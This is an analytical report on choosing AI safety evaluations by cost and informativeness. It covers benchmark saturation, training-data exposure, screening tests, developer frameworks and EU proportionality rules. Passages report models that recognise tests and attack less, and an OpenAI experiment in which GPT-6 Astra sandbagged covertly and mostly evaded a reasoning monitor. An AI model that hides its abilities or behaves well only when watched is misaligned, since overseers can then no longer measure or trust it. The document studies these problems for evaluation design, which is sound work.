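A once-informative benchmark can become nearly worthless while its cost stays the same. The most familiar cause is saturation. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company's previous leading model in cybersecurity, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%.

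A perfect score on ExploitBench shows that GPT-6 Astra is better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not by how much. OpenAI will also struggle to learn anything from the next model's result. A test can't provide more information than the uncertainty about its result, so if OpenAI were 98% sure that its next model would also score 100%, running ExploitBench again could provide at most 0.14 bits. On ExploitGym, a harder test of the same skill, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, which leaves plenty of room to measure later models.

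Saturation can happen within months. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A tester can raise the game's difficulty, but most question sets have no such setting.

Scores can also bunch together well below the maximum. Anthropic's September system card compares three Claude models on the Virology Capabilities Test. All three scored between 0.55 and 0.59, so the test barely distinguishes them.

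Tests that people grade by hand often leave more room for scores to rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges decide whether an AI agent's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the test first appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5%.

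Another cause is exposure to a benchmark's questions or answers during training, which makes a model's score partly a measure of memory. Kassianik and colleagues checked for this on a well-known public exercise in which models investigate a simulated attack on a company. They gave models the questions without the computer records needed to answer them. Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0% of the points, compared with 93.9% when it had the records, and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% compared with 81.0%. Claude Fable 5 earned only 14.6% without the records, so subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score would not correct for exposure.

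OpenAI had the same worry about ExploitBench and built a new version from software flaws of the previous three months. New questions restore some of the lost information, but they cost money to write and will also go out of date.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often and more often stated that they were in a test. The attack rate alone cannot show whether the newer models are better behaved or are holding back because they expect testers to be watching. Looking only at runs where the model did not mention a test would help somewhat, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

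The loss can be severe even for an expensive test. Test A in the earlier example flags 95% of dangerous models and has a decision value of $3.575m. If dangerous models recognise the test 20% of the time and behave well whenever they do, it flags only 76% of them and its decision value falls to about $1.8m. If they recognise it 40% of the time, its decision value is zero, because even a clear result would leave the chance of danger slightly above 5%. The test costs the developer $1m in every case.

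This loss may affect realistic tests too, although they are harder to tell apart from ordinary use. The Institute's scenario was unusually realistic, with a real software project as its target, and the newer models still often stated that they were in a test.

### Realistic tests that cost little to run

Some of the most informative tests are cheap to repeat. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing whether an AI agent can break in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both compromised the whole network without human help in every completed run. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per GPT-6.2 Astra run, less than twice the $94.58 that Kassianik and colleagues spent testing Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench.

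Results changed much more sharply on the range than on the benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the range, although it solved 87.2% of Cybench's challenges once the testers had a verified account. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time, while its scores were 12 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's on ExploitGym and 21.5 points higher on ExploitBench. A developer could not have predicted the change on the range from the benchmark scores, because breaking into a network takes a long series of steps, and an agent that cannot do one of them fails.

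The Institute regards the result as support for OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the company's two capability thresholds. The result probably overstates how easily the models could attack a well-defended company, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the Institute had intended.

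Epoch ran a similarly realistic test on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working from security fixes that had not yet reached users. On Epoch's index of cybersecurity benchmarks, the best open-weight model in October trailed the best closed models by six to seven months. A reader who saw only that lag might be reassured, and would not learn that such a model can already attack a browser with more than 200 million users. Someone deciding how quickly to send out security fixes would learn much more from the $6,000 test.

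These figures exclude the specialist labour of designing a realistic network. However, a developer that divides benefit by running cost would rightly rank an existing range highly. Software can check whether an agent has taken over a network, so the test doesn't need the participants and graders who make human studies expensive.

### Whether price tracks informativeness

Spending more on an evaluation does not always make it more informative. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt revealed a good deal about Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench. But when Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per attempt on an exercise in investigating an attack, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, with an interval for the difference from −4.9 to 6.9 points. Extra money helps when the budget is holding the model back, but DeepSeek tended to spend it on more searches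 after it had already missed the important clue.

Elaborate tests can also contradict each other. The consultancy SemiAnalysis built the GDPx benchmark with 14 specialist partners, who helped write 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, the reverse of what Epoch found by hand grading. Both results may be right, because the tasks differ. A developer would have to decide which set of tasks is closer to the risk it cares about, and knowing what each set cost to write would not help it decide.

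Human studies vary just as widely. The laboratory trial took tens of thousands of hours, but so few participants completed the core tasks that its results were still consistent with a doubling of the odds of success. Anthropic's three chemists disagreed about how much the model helped. Human red-teamers can follow up on whatever a model does and so find failures that a fixed set of prompts would miss, but their results depend more on who the testers are and are harder to repeat.

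The cheap results also err in different directions. Biology benchmarks suggested more help for novices than the laboratory trial detected, and GPT-6.2 Astra looked better on Epoch's index than in its graded work. But the $0.80 cap and the refusals made models look less capable than they were, and Mythos 5's answers about harm made it look safer. A developer therefore cannot correct cheap tests by discounting them all equally.

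The more informative tests closely match the question behind the decision. They have the right users, a realistic budget, the relevant safeguards on or off, and a task long enough to expose the weak step. Some of these features cost a lot, but other improvements, such as raising a spending limit or checking whether a model refused, cost a few dollars or nothing. Checking a benchmark's quality before using it is also fairly cheap and often worthwhile. In October, Epoch published verdicts on four more benchmarks, grading one as verified and three as flawed. It could not reach a verdict on another four because they came with too little information.

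## Screening with cheap tests before running costly ones

A developer can screen models by running a cheap test on all of them and using each result to decide whether to run a costly one. OpenAI does this, and European rules for the most advanced models call for something similar.

### How developers decide which tests to run

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a two-stage procedure. Before releasing any model the framework covers, OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of abilities related to severe harm. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. An internal safety group then reviews the results. If no score has crossed its threshold, the group may conclude that the model has neither level of capability and end the inquiry. If the group wants more evidence,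 it can ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study by an outside organisation.

OpenAI requires the first-stage tests for every new frontier model it plans to release, but for a minor update only if the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly. It also intends the deep dives as a periodic check on whether the automated tests' results are correct.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, says that some tests can help rule a capability out but cannot establish that a model has it. When OpenAI has been unable to rule a capability out, it has sometimes treated the model as having it, even without direct evidence. For some risks, the company prefers not to rely on testing before release. For example, it thinks monitoring after release is a better defence against influence operations.

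OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the procedure in use. Four automated tests measured whether the model had High capability in biology, mostly by asking it to find faults in laboratory procedures. It crossed the threshold on three of them, so OpenAI treated it as High, while noting that laboratory studies might later change that conclusion. Astra crossed one of those thresholds, set at 80%, only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised its score from 63.3% to 90.0%. This scoring is cautious because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer.

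Four other tests looked for Critical capability in biology, which includes helping an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat.

| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package their contents | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
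| Which mutations will appear in a virus that infects bacteria, and in its host (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

No score crossed its threshold, so OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need Critical safeguards for biology. The thresholds are preliminary, and OpenAI acknowledges that three were difficult to set. It relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Astra did so well on early cybersecurity tests that OpenAI had to investigate further. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out Critical capability. Before reaching a final verdict, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring added as a precaution needed about 20% as much computing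 power as the work it monitored.

The deep dive that followed included attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's specialists supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser's official release after 41 hours of total work and took control of the operating system within 12 hours. The security firm Irregular also tested the model and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

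Anthropic used a similar rule in an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which let the company deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds that called for stronger ones. This rule required a margin, whereas OpenAI's group may stop when a score is just below the threshold. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. The current version (2026), in force since July, provides for Risk Reports and outside review of them. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, can request such a review. An outside reviewer could notice that the company had stopped testing too early.

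Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks ranks tests by benefit per unit cost. Cost does affect the order of testing, because automated tests come first and resource-intensive ones follow only when the safety group wants them. This avoids the problem described earlier, in which cheap tests use up the budget before the developer reaches an expensive one. But it creates another risk: the developer may never run the expensive test because a cheap one gave a false all-clear.

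### How European law weighs information against burden

Mougan and colleagues describe how a regulator could decide which evaluations to demand. Several of them work at the European AI Office, which will have to make such decisions, though they write in a personal capacity. Under EU law, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced, and they apply each requirement to evaluations.

**Suitability** sets a minimum level of effectiveness. An evaluation must provide enough information about the risk, given how the developer will release the model and how its outputs could lead to harm. A test that falls short is unsuitable however little it costs. In the earlier example, Test B, the $1,000 benchmark that supplied 0.0026 bits, would probably fail here, before anyone compared its cost with Test A's. Mougan and colleagues do not propose a number for the minimum and leave setting one to further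 research.

The necessity requirement rules out wasteful tests. Test A provides 0.240 bits for $1m, so a test that provided 0.2 bits for $1.2m would be unnecessary. The remaining tests form a Pareto frontier, where getting more information means accepting more burden.

A single method can give many points on this frontier, because the evaluator can change the number of tasks or the tools the model may use. A long run of a simple method might therefore be unnecessary if a short run of a better method costs the same and reveals more. Measurements of effectiveness are uncertain, so Mougan and colleagues would let the regulator treat two tests as equally effective if the difference between them is negligible for the risk in question. Only the less burdensome test would then be necessary.

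Balancing means choosing a point on the frontier. A regulator should reject a test if its burden clearly outweighs the value of its information, and consider a less demanding one instead. Whether the burden is justified depends on how likely and severe the harm could be, and on how confident the regulator is in those estimates. If nobody has estimated the risk, the regulator can start from early signs such as the model's training data, its expected number of users, or whether anyone will be able to download it.

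A benefit-cost ratio would combine all three steps into one number. Tests A and B can both lie on the frontier, since A is more informative and B is cheaper, but a ratio measured in bits would rank B far higher. Under Mougan and colleagues' approach, a regulator removes B if it is too weak to be suitable, then judges whether A is worth its burden. A's decision value of $3.575m would easily justify a price of $1m, but not $5m. However, the approach gives a regulator much less guidance when several suitable tests remain, and Mougan and colleagues accept that the final choice needs a "scientifically grounded normative judgment".

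They suggest starting with light tests, such as simple multiple-choice questions, and moving to heavier ones if the results are inconclusive, saturated or worrying. Testing continues until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Mougan and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, gives reaching that confidence considerable weight against the burden of testing. They also note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already makes more extensive evaluation depend on the results of "lighter-touch" tests. The code requires evaluations to be rigorous, address specific risk scenarios and match the model's expected use.

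Their case study concerns an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three evaluation methods.

| Method | What the model has to do | Strengths | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit flaws planted in sections of code that it is shown | Failure is informative | Low set-up and running costs |
| BountyBench | Complete a range of tasks from different stages of an attack, in conditions close to those of professional work | Shows gradual progress and where the model fails | Several systems to set up, and more computing |
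| CyberGym | Find and exploit a large and varied set of flaws from start to finish | Most realistic, and has the most tasks | Apparently the highest |

HonestCyberEval removes much of the difficulty of a real attack by directing the model to the faulty code. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. A regulator might therefore require only HonestCyberEval at first, then BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk. All three leave out some kinds of cyberattack, such as attacks on encryption.

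The case study illustrates the reasoning but doesn't test it. Mougan and colleagues compare the methods by their design and don't report prices or error rates, so readers can't check how much information each extra unit of burden adds. They ask researchers who build evaluations to publish such comparisons.

### How accurate a screening test must be

In the Test A example, with a 10% chance of danger, a $100m loss and $5m safeguards, always running the test costs the developer $2.43m on average, including the test's $1m price.

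Suppose the developer runs a $1,000 screening test first. If the screen flags the model, the developer runs Test A and follows its result. Otherwise, the developer releases the model without safeguards. The table compares two screens, assuming their errors are independent of Test A's.

| | Always run Test A | Screen with sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.80 | Screen with sensitivity 0.99, specificity 0.50 |
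|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of running Test A | 100% | 25% | 55% |
| Cost of testing | $1.000m | $0.251m | $0.550m |
| Cost of safeguards | $0.925m | $0.423m | $0.695m |
| Expected loss from releasing a dangerous model | $0.500m | $3.350m | $0.595m |
| Total | $2.425m | $4.024m | $1.840m |

The first screen saves $749,000 on testing, but it clears 30% of dangerous models, which adds $2.85m to the expected loss from releasing one. The second screen raises a false alarm for half of all safe models, yet it saves the developer $585,000 overall because it clears only one dangerous model in a hundred. In millions of dollars, the average total for any $1,000 screen is

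11.351 − 8.925 × sensitivity − 1.35 × specificity

A percentage point of sensitivity is therefore worth $89,250 and a point of specificity only $13,500. A false alarm makes the developer run Test A needlessly and occasionally add unnecessary safeguards, whereas a missed danger can cost $100m. Even if the first screen never flagged a safe model, the total would be $3.75m, still much worse than always running Test A. To beat that policy, a screen needs a sensitivity of at least 0.92 if its specificity is 0.50, and at least 0.85 if its specificity is perfect.

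The first screen's all-clear can easily mislead the developer into skipping Test A. It lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 4%, which is below the 5% at which safeguards become worth their cost. If no other test were available, the developer would be right to release the model without safeguards. But Test A costs $1m and, at a 4% chance of danger, would still reduce the expected loss by $3.13m. It is worth its cost unless the chance of danger is below about 1.7%. The second screen's all-clear lowers the chance to 0.2%, so the developer can safely stop testing there.

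The less dangerous a model seems before testing, the less sensitive a screen needs to be. If the initial chance of danger is 2% instead of 10%, always running Test A costs $1.69m on average, and using the first screen costs $1.05m. At 2%, a screen with a specificity of 0.80 needs a sensitivity of only about 0.34 to be better than always running Test A. This supports OpenAI's lighter treatment of minor updates and Anthropic's practice of sometimes skipping uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. However, a screen that was good enough for a small update may be far too weak for the next major model.

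A developer can also combine several insensitive screens into a sensitive one. Suppose it runs four tests like the first screen, each with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80, and runs Test A if any of the four flags the model. If the tests' errors are independent, the combined screen flags 99% of dangerous models and clears 41% of safe ones, at an average total cost of $1.95m. OpenAI's rule has this form, since its safety group can end the inquiry on the scores alone only if no score has crossed its threshold.

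But the four tests may miss the same dangerous models. Suppose 15% of dangerous models evade all four tests, and each test flags enough of the rest to keep its average sensitivity at 0.70. The four tests together then flag only 85% of dangerous models, and the average total rises to $3.22m, which is worse than always running Test A.

Sometimes the developer should add safeguards after a flag and skip the costly test. With the second screen, this costs $2.85m on average, about $1m more than running Test A. But if Test A delays the release by 20 working days at $100,000 a day, running it after a flag costs $2.94m on average, slightly more than adding safeguards immediately. Delay may be partly why a company treats a model as dangerous when it can't rule the danger out, though the company may also want to be careful.

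A screen becomes less useful as ordinary models improve. Once nearly every safe model can pass an easy test, the screen's specificity approaches zero and the developer runs Test A almost every time. If the second screen's specificity falls to 0.10, it saves only about $45,000 per model, but the developer has wasted little on the screen itself and no additional dangerous models get through. OpenAI faced this problem with Astra, since two of the three High biology tests Astra passed may be saturated, and OpenAI is considering retiring both. A fall in sensitivity is much more dangerous, because the screen then clears models it should have flagged.

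### When failing a test rules out danger

A model's failure on a screening test is strong evidence of safety only if the model would need the tested skill to do harm. HonestCyberEval nearly meets this condition for the attacker in the case study, because exploiting a software flaw requires turning faulty code into a working attack. But a model might be bad at exploiting the planted flaws and better at exploiting other kinds.

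The condition is harder to meet in biology. All four of OpenAI's tests for Critical capability concern the design of new biological threats. But OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if, with the right equipment, it could produce a known, regulated biological threat from start to finish without human help. Such a model might need little skill at designing new threats, so the four results are little evidence about this second route to Critical. OpenAI is working to cover additional routes.

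The task must also be easier than doing the real harm. OpenAI argues that its human-protein test is more constrained than an open-ended design problem, so a low score may indicate limited Critical capability. The same reasoning applies to HonestCyberEval, but it depends on where the developer sets the threshold. On the virus-shell test, a simple baseline using a freely available protein model scored 0.288 and Astra scored 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600. Astra far outscored the baseline and missed the threshold by only 12%, and narrowly failing a demanding test does not show that a model lacks the skill.

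A low score can also be falsely reassuring because the test is faulty. On a protein-binding test that OpenAI is now retiring, Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol and a threshold of 30%. OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had inferred from the name of a software variable that each problem had only one right answer. A score that depends partly on noticing such a clue is a poor measure of skill in biology.

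Even on a well-designed test, failure means little if the tester did not draw out the model's full ability. Claude Fable 5's score of 0% on Cybench, for example, came entirely from refusals. To avoid this problem, OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best supporting software. If the company plans to release a model's weights, the framework also calls for trying to retrain it, since attackers could do the same. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it.

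AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a developer needs an upper bound on a model's abilities to clear it, not a lower bound. It suggests adding a safety buffer to each score, equal to a conservative estimate of the gain from better elicitation. A buffer of 14% would have pushed Astra's result on the virus-shell test just over the threshold, but not its results on the other three. OpenAI has since stated that it uses "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk, but the rule doesn't specify a number for them.

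A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether it could detect this, OpenAI instructed its models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. An automated monitor then checked the models' written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor detected nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch Astra reliably if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

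The experiment shows that Astra can hide its abilities when told to, not that it does so by choice. But even occasional sandbagging can make a screening test not worth running. If dangerous models deliberately failed the second screen more than about 7% of the time, and Test A could still detect them, the developer would do better to skip the screen and always run Test A. If the same models could also sandbag on Test A, the developer would need a different costly test. Under OpenAI's framework, the developer could either find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or replace the score with a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have achieved if it had tried.

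Such an estimate, like a safety buffer, makes the screen flag more models, both dangerous and safe. In the example with Test A, this is worthwhile as long as specificity falls by less than about 6.6 percentage points for each point of sensitivity gained.

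## Corrections to the ratio, tried on one example

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop low costs from dominating the benefit-cost ratio, and Tests A and B show how these corrections differ. Test A, the $1m study, provides 0.240 bits of information, and Test B, the $1,000 benchmark, provides 0.0026. B's plain ratio is 11 times A's, although only A can change the developer's decision. In the table, b is a test's benefit in bits and c is its cost.

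| Correction | Score | A ranks above B when |
|---|---|---|
| Damping constant | b / (c + ξ) | ξ is above about $10,000 |
| Cost exponent | b / c^w | w is below about 0.65 |
| Cost cooling | b / c^w, with w falling from 1 to 0 as the money runs out | about 35% of the budget has gone |
| Weighted difference | b − λc | λ is below about 0.24 bits per $1m |
| Net decision value | decision value − c, both in money | always (A gains $2.575m, B loses $1,000) |
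| Minimum benefit | b / c, leaving out tests below the minimum | the minimum is between 0.0026 and 0.240 bits |
| Deduction for error | (b − k) / c | k is above about 0.0024 bits |

Each of these corrections can rank A first at a reasonable setting. They differ in how a developer would find that setting and in which of the ratio's three problems they fix: errors in the estimates, tests that can't be divided or that overlap, and a poor measure of benefit.

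### Adding a constant to every cost

Adding a damping constant ξ to each cost raises small costs by a much larger proportion than large ones. If ξ is $10,000, A's cost rises by 1% and B's rises elevenfold, which is enough to cancel B's lead.

Jagdhuber and colleagues propose setting ξ to either the mean or the highest cost of the candidates. If A and B are the only candidates, the mean is $500,500, and using it makes A's score 31 times B's. Setting ξ to the highest cost makes A's score 46 times B's.

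But the mean depends on what else is on the list. If the developer lists 120 tests like B alongside A, the mean falls to about $9,300 and the B-type tests rank first again. Jagdhuber and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that a few very high costs can distort both settings, and suggest using quantiles instead. But in safety testing the expensive outlier may be the one informative test, and the median cost of this list, $1,000, is far too low to help A.

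The unit of cost can also change the ranking. Turney's *Cost-Sensitive Classification* describes an older rule called EG2, which adds 1 to every cost. If the developer records costs in dollars, adding 1 changes almost nothing and B stays ahead, but if the developer records them in millions of dollars, the rule adds $1m to each cost and A leads by a factor of about 50.

Jagdhuber and colleagues tested the mean-cost version in the biomarker simulations described earlier. Setting E had a loose budget, and the other three had tight ones.

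| Setting | Relevant features found: plain ratio | Relevant features found: mean-cost version | Share of picks that were relevant: plain ratio | Share of picks that were relevant: mean-cost version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 69.3% | 78.3% | 37.9% | 59.8% |
| F | 40.2% | 40.3% | 68.2% | 89.9% |
| C | 29.1% | 25.2% | 92.5% | 97.4% |
| H | 27.9% | 27.0% | 85.7% | 92.0% |

In Settings E and F, which had 1,500 features each, damping removed much of the noise and lost none of the relevant features. In Setting C it removed a little noise but found only about 7.6 of the 30 relevant features on average, compared with 8.7 for the plain ratio. With the highest cost as the constant, damping found 7.1, and the cost-blind method found 5.8. The mean-cost version found fewer relevant features than the plain ratio in seven of the eight tight-budget settings for which the team reported these figures.

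The loss in Setting C arose because adding the mean cost greatly weakened the method's preference for cheap features. Costs there ranged from 0.1 to 1, a tenfold difference. Adding the mean of about 0.55 to both reduces that to a factor of 2.4. Jagdhuber and colleagues still prefer the mean-cost version to the plain ratio as a general choice, because it loses only a little accuracy under tight budgets and is much safer under loose ones.

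Heavy damping can waste a tight budget. Suppose a developer has $100,000, enough for either one expert study or 100 benchmarks at $1,000 each. Each benchmark covers a separate risk and provides half as much benefit as the study. If ξ is set to the highest cost, $100,000, the study narrowly ranks first and uses up the budget. Together, the benchmarks would have provided 50 times as much benefit.

Damping mainly addresses the first fault, because a small cost then magnifies chance errors less. It can't correct a poor measure of benefit. Suppose Tests C and D from the earlier example cost the same. Test C provides more bits, so it ranks first whatever the constant, although only Test D has any decision value at a 10% chance of danger.

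### Raising the cost to a power

A cost exponent (w) of 1 gives the plain ratio, and an exponent of 0 ignores cost. Test A costs 1,000 times as much as Test B and provides 92 times as many bits, so it ranks higher if 1,000^w is less than 92. A square root (w = 0.5) is enough, since it reduces the cost difference to a factor of about 32. CS-ID3, another older rule that Turney describes, divides the square of the information by the cost, which ranks tests in the same order as dividing the information by the square root of the cost.

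Unlike a damping constant, an exponent works the same way in any currency or unit. But it does little to stop nearly free tests from ranking too high. If the developer counts only a $10 running cost for Test B, the square root ranks B above A again. To rank A first, w would have to be below 0.39, while the damping constant would only need to rise from about $10,000 to $11,000.

The best exponent depends on the problem. In *Pareto-efficient Acquisition Functions for Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization*, Guinet, Perrone and Archambeau (2020) tried different exponents on 144 problems in which software searches for the best settings of a machine-learning model. When time was limited, an exponent of about 0.2 worked best, and the plain ratio did badly even on small budgets. In a separate comparison with a fixed number of trials, an exponent of 0.1 halved the running time for a 1% loss of accuracy.

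This seems to conflict with the biomarker simulations, where the plain ratio did well on tight budgets. A likely reason is that each relevant biomarker adds to the prediction, whereas only the best result counts in a search for the best settings. A developer looking for a model's worst failure should probably use a lower exponent than a developer testing for many separate risks.

Teisseyre and Klonecki (2021), in *Controlling costs in feature selection*, propose choosing the exponent from the data. Their method makes a selection with each of a range of exponents, starting at zero, and keeps the selection with the most estimated information. This extends the two-pass algorithm described earlier, so it also helps with indivisible tests. With a budget of exactly $1m, the method selects A at low exponents and B at high ones, and keeps A.

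However, the method relies on estimates of information that may be wrong. Seven of the worthless pass/fail tests described earlier would appear to provide 0.28 bits for $7,000 (about 0.04 bits each), so using the method would mean buying them instead of A.

Teisseyre and Klonecki tested their method on the records of 6,500 intensive-care patients, predicting which patients had high blood pressure and using laboratory prices as costs. Both their method and a cost-blind one chose age first. The cost-blind method then chose an expensive blood test, while theirs chose weight, which costs almost nothing to record. Their method predicted better when the budget was 10% or 25% of the cost of all the measurements, but the cost-blind method tended to do better at 50% and 75%.

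At high budgets, their method could have matched the cost-blind selection by choosing an exponent of zero. It chose a higher exponent because the resulting selection had more estimated information, but the predictions were slightly worse than with the cost-blind selection. Klonecki (2025), in *Cost-constrained feature selection using information theory*, accepts that a developer of such models may not need cost information at all if the budget is large and few features are relevant.

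### Cost cooling

Cost cooling starts with the plain ratio and lowers the exponent as the money runs out:

w = money remaining / starting budget

Lee, Perrone and colleagues introduced cooling in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization* (2020) after finding that the plain ratio did worse than ignoring cost on 9 of 20 tuning problems. In one of the nine, the best settings were among the most expensive to try, so dividing by cost steered the search away from them. Cooling usually beat either the ratio or the rule that ignores cost, but not always both.

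The idea is to learn from cheap trials before running expensive ones. Lee and colleagues' full method also spends the first eighth of the budget on cheap trials spread widely over the possible settings. When they removed each part in turn on one problem, they found that this wide start contributed more than the cooling. A developer could copy the wide start by first running one cheap test for each kind of risk, instead of many for the same kind.

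Cooling works less well with a few large, indivisible tests, because the weight on cost falls only as the budget is spent. An expensive test may reach the top of the ranking after the developer can no longer afford it. Suppose the developer has plenty of tests like B and each seems as informative as the last. Under the rule, it buys them until about 35% of the budget has gone. The remaining 65% must then cover the $1m for A, so the starting budget has to be at least $1.53m. With $1.2m, A would reach the top of the ranking when only about $785,000 was left.

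Guinet and colleagues also object that a developer must fix the budget in advance, and that this choice can greatly affect the result. A safety team whose launch date keeps moving may not know how much testing time it has left.

### Subtracting the cost

A weighted difference, b − λc, converts the cost into bits and subtracts it from the benefit. *mC-ReliefF* (Bolón-Canedo, Remeseiro and colleagues, 2014) similarly adds a cost term to an established method for scoring features. Test A ranks above Test B if λ is below about 0.24 bits per $1m, that is, if the developer values a bit at more than about $4.2m.

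Subtracting cost from benefit can show when a test is too expensive to run at all, which a ratio cannot. In their paper on the Gittins index, Xie and colleagues point out that when every trial costs the same, improvement per unit cost selects the same trials whether that cost is 0.0001 or 1,000,000. If A and B both became a hundred times more expensive, the plain ratio would still rank them in the same order, even though A would then cost $100m and could save at most a few million.

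Teisseyre and Klonecki complain that an earlier method of this kind gave users no way to choose the weight. Xie and colleagues give λ two possible meanings. If the budget is fixed, λ is larger when the budget is smaller. If the searcher can stop at any time, λ converts costs into the same unit as benefits.

However, no single dollar value per bit is right for every test. At a 10% chance of danger, Test A's decision value is about $15m per bit and Test D's is about $27m, while Tests B and C have no decision value. If the developer used A's rate for every test, it would value Test C at about $2.8m. It would also buy Test B, whose 0.0026 bits would appear to be worth about $39,000.

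### Putting benefit and cost in money

Net decision value avoids the conversion by measuring benefit in money from the start. It is the only correction in the table that directly fixes a poor measure of benefit, because it accounts for the decision and the cost of a mistake.

Turney compared five methods on five sets of medical data, with penalties for a wrong diagnosis ranging from $10 to $10,000. Only Turney's own method, ICET, spent more on tests as the penalty rose. The plain ratio, EG2 and CS-ID3 all ignored the penalty, a limitation that *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023) also notes. Adjusting the cost side of a ratio therefore does not make it sensitive to the stakes.

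ICET also addresses another weakness of rules that evaluate only the next test. Such a rule may run all the cheap tests first and then need the expensive one anyway. ICET runs EG2 with many sets of false prices, which can make cheap tests seem more expensive or an expensive one seem cheaper, and keeps the set that leads to the lowest total cost of tests and mistakes. This requires many past cases with known outcomes, which AI developers mostly lack.

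Net value also gives a rule for when to stop testing. In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) stop a search when no remaining trial has an expected improvement greater than its cost. They prove that, with either of two ways of choosing trials, this rule does no worse on average than stopping after the first trial.

The developer in the example would stop after Test A. Suppose it could buy a second, equally accurate study with independent errors. If Test A had flagged the model, a clear result from the second study would still leave a 5.5% chance of danger, so the developer would keep the safeguards and the study would be worth nothing. If Test A had cleared the model, the second study would be worth about $57,000, far less than its $1m price.

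But a developer who looks only one test ahead can also stop too early, because they would never buy the first of many independent tests like B. Net value accounts for overlap and indivisibility only if the developer calculates it for whole sets of tests.

The developer also needs a parameter again if it cannot afford every worthwhile test. Test A returns $3.575 for each dollar spent. If tests of another risk would return $5 per dollar, the developer should buy those first, even though A is worth more than it costs. The developer then has to multiply every cost by the return it could get elsewhere. In Xie and colleagues' rule for fixed budgets, λ is that multiplier.

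### Setting a minimum benefit

Another option is to rule out weak tests before dividing by cost. Any minimum between 0.0026 and 0.240 bits removes Test B and keeps Test A. The suitability requirement that Mougan and colleagues draw from European law works this way.

Guinet and colleagues instead set a minimum benefit relative to the best option. Their rule keeps every option whose estimated benefit is within a chosen fraction of the highest, then picks the one with the lowest cost. On their tuning problems, it did better than both the plain ratio and the rule that ignores cost, except when they set the fraction to penalise cost very heavily.

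Suppose a new test, E, provides 0.20 bits for $20,000. With a relative minimum of 80%, the developer would choose E, which provides 83% of A's information at a fiftieth of the price. Test B would fail the minimum because it provides only about 1% of A's information. However, a relative minimum doesn't help if every available test is weak, because even B would pass if it were the most informative test on the list.

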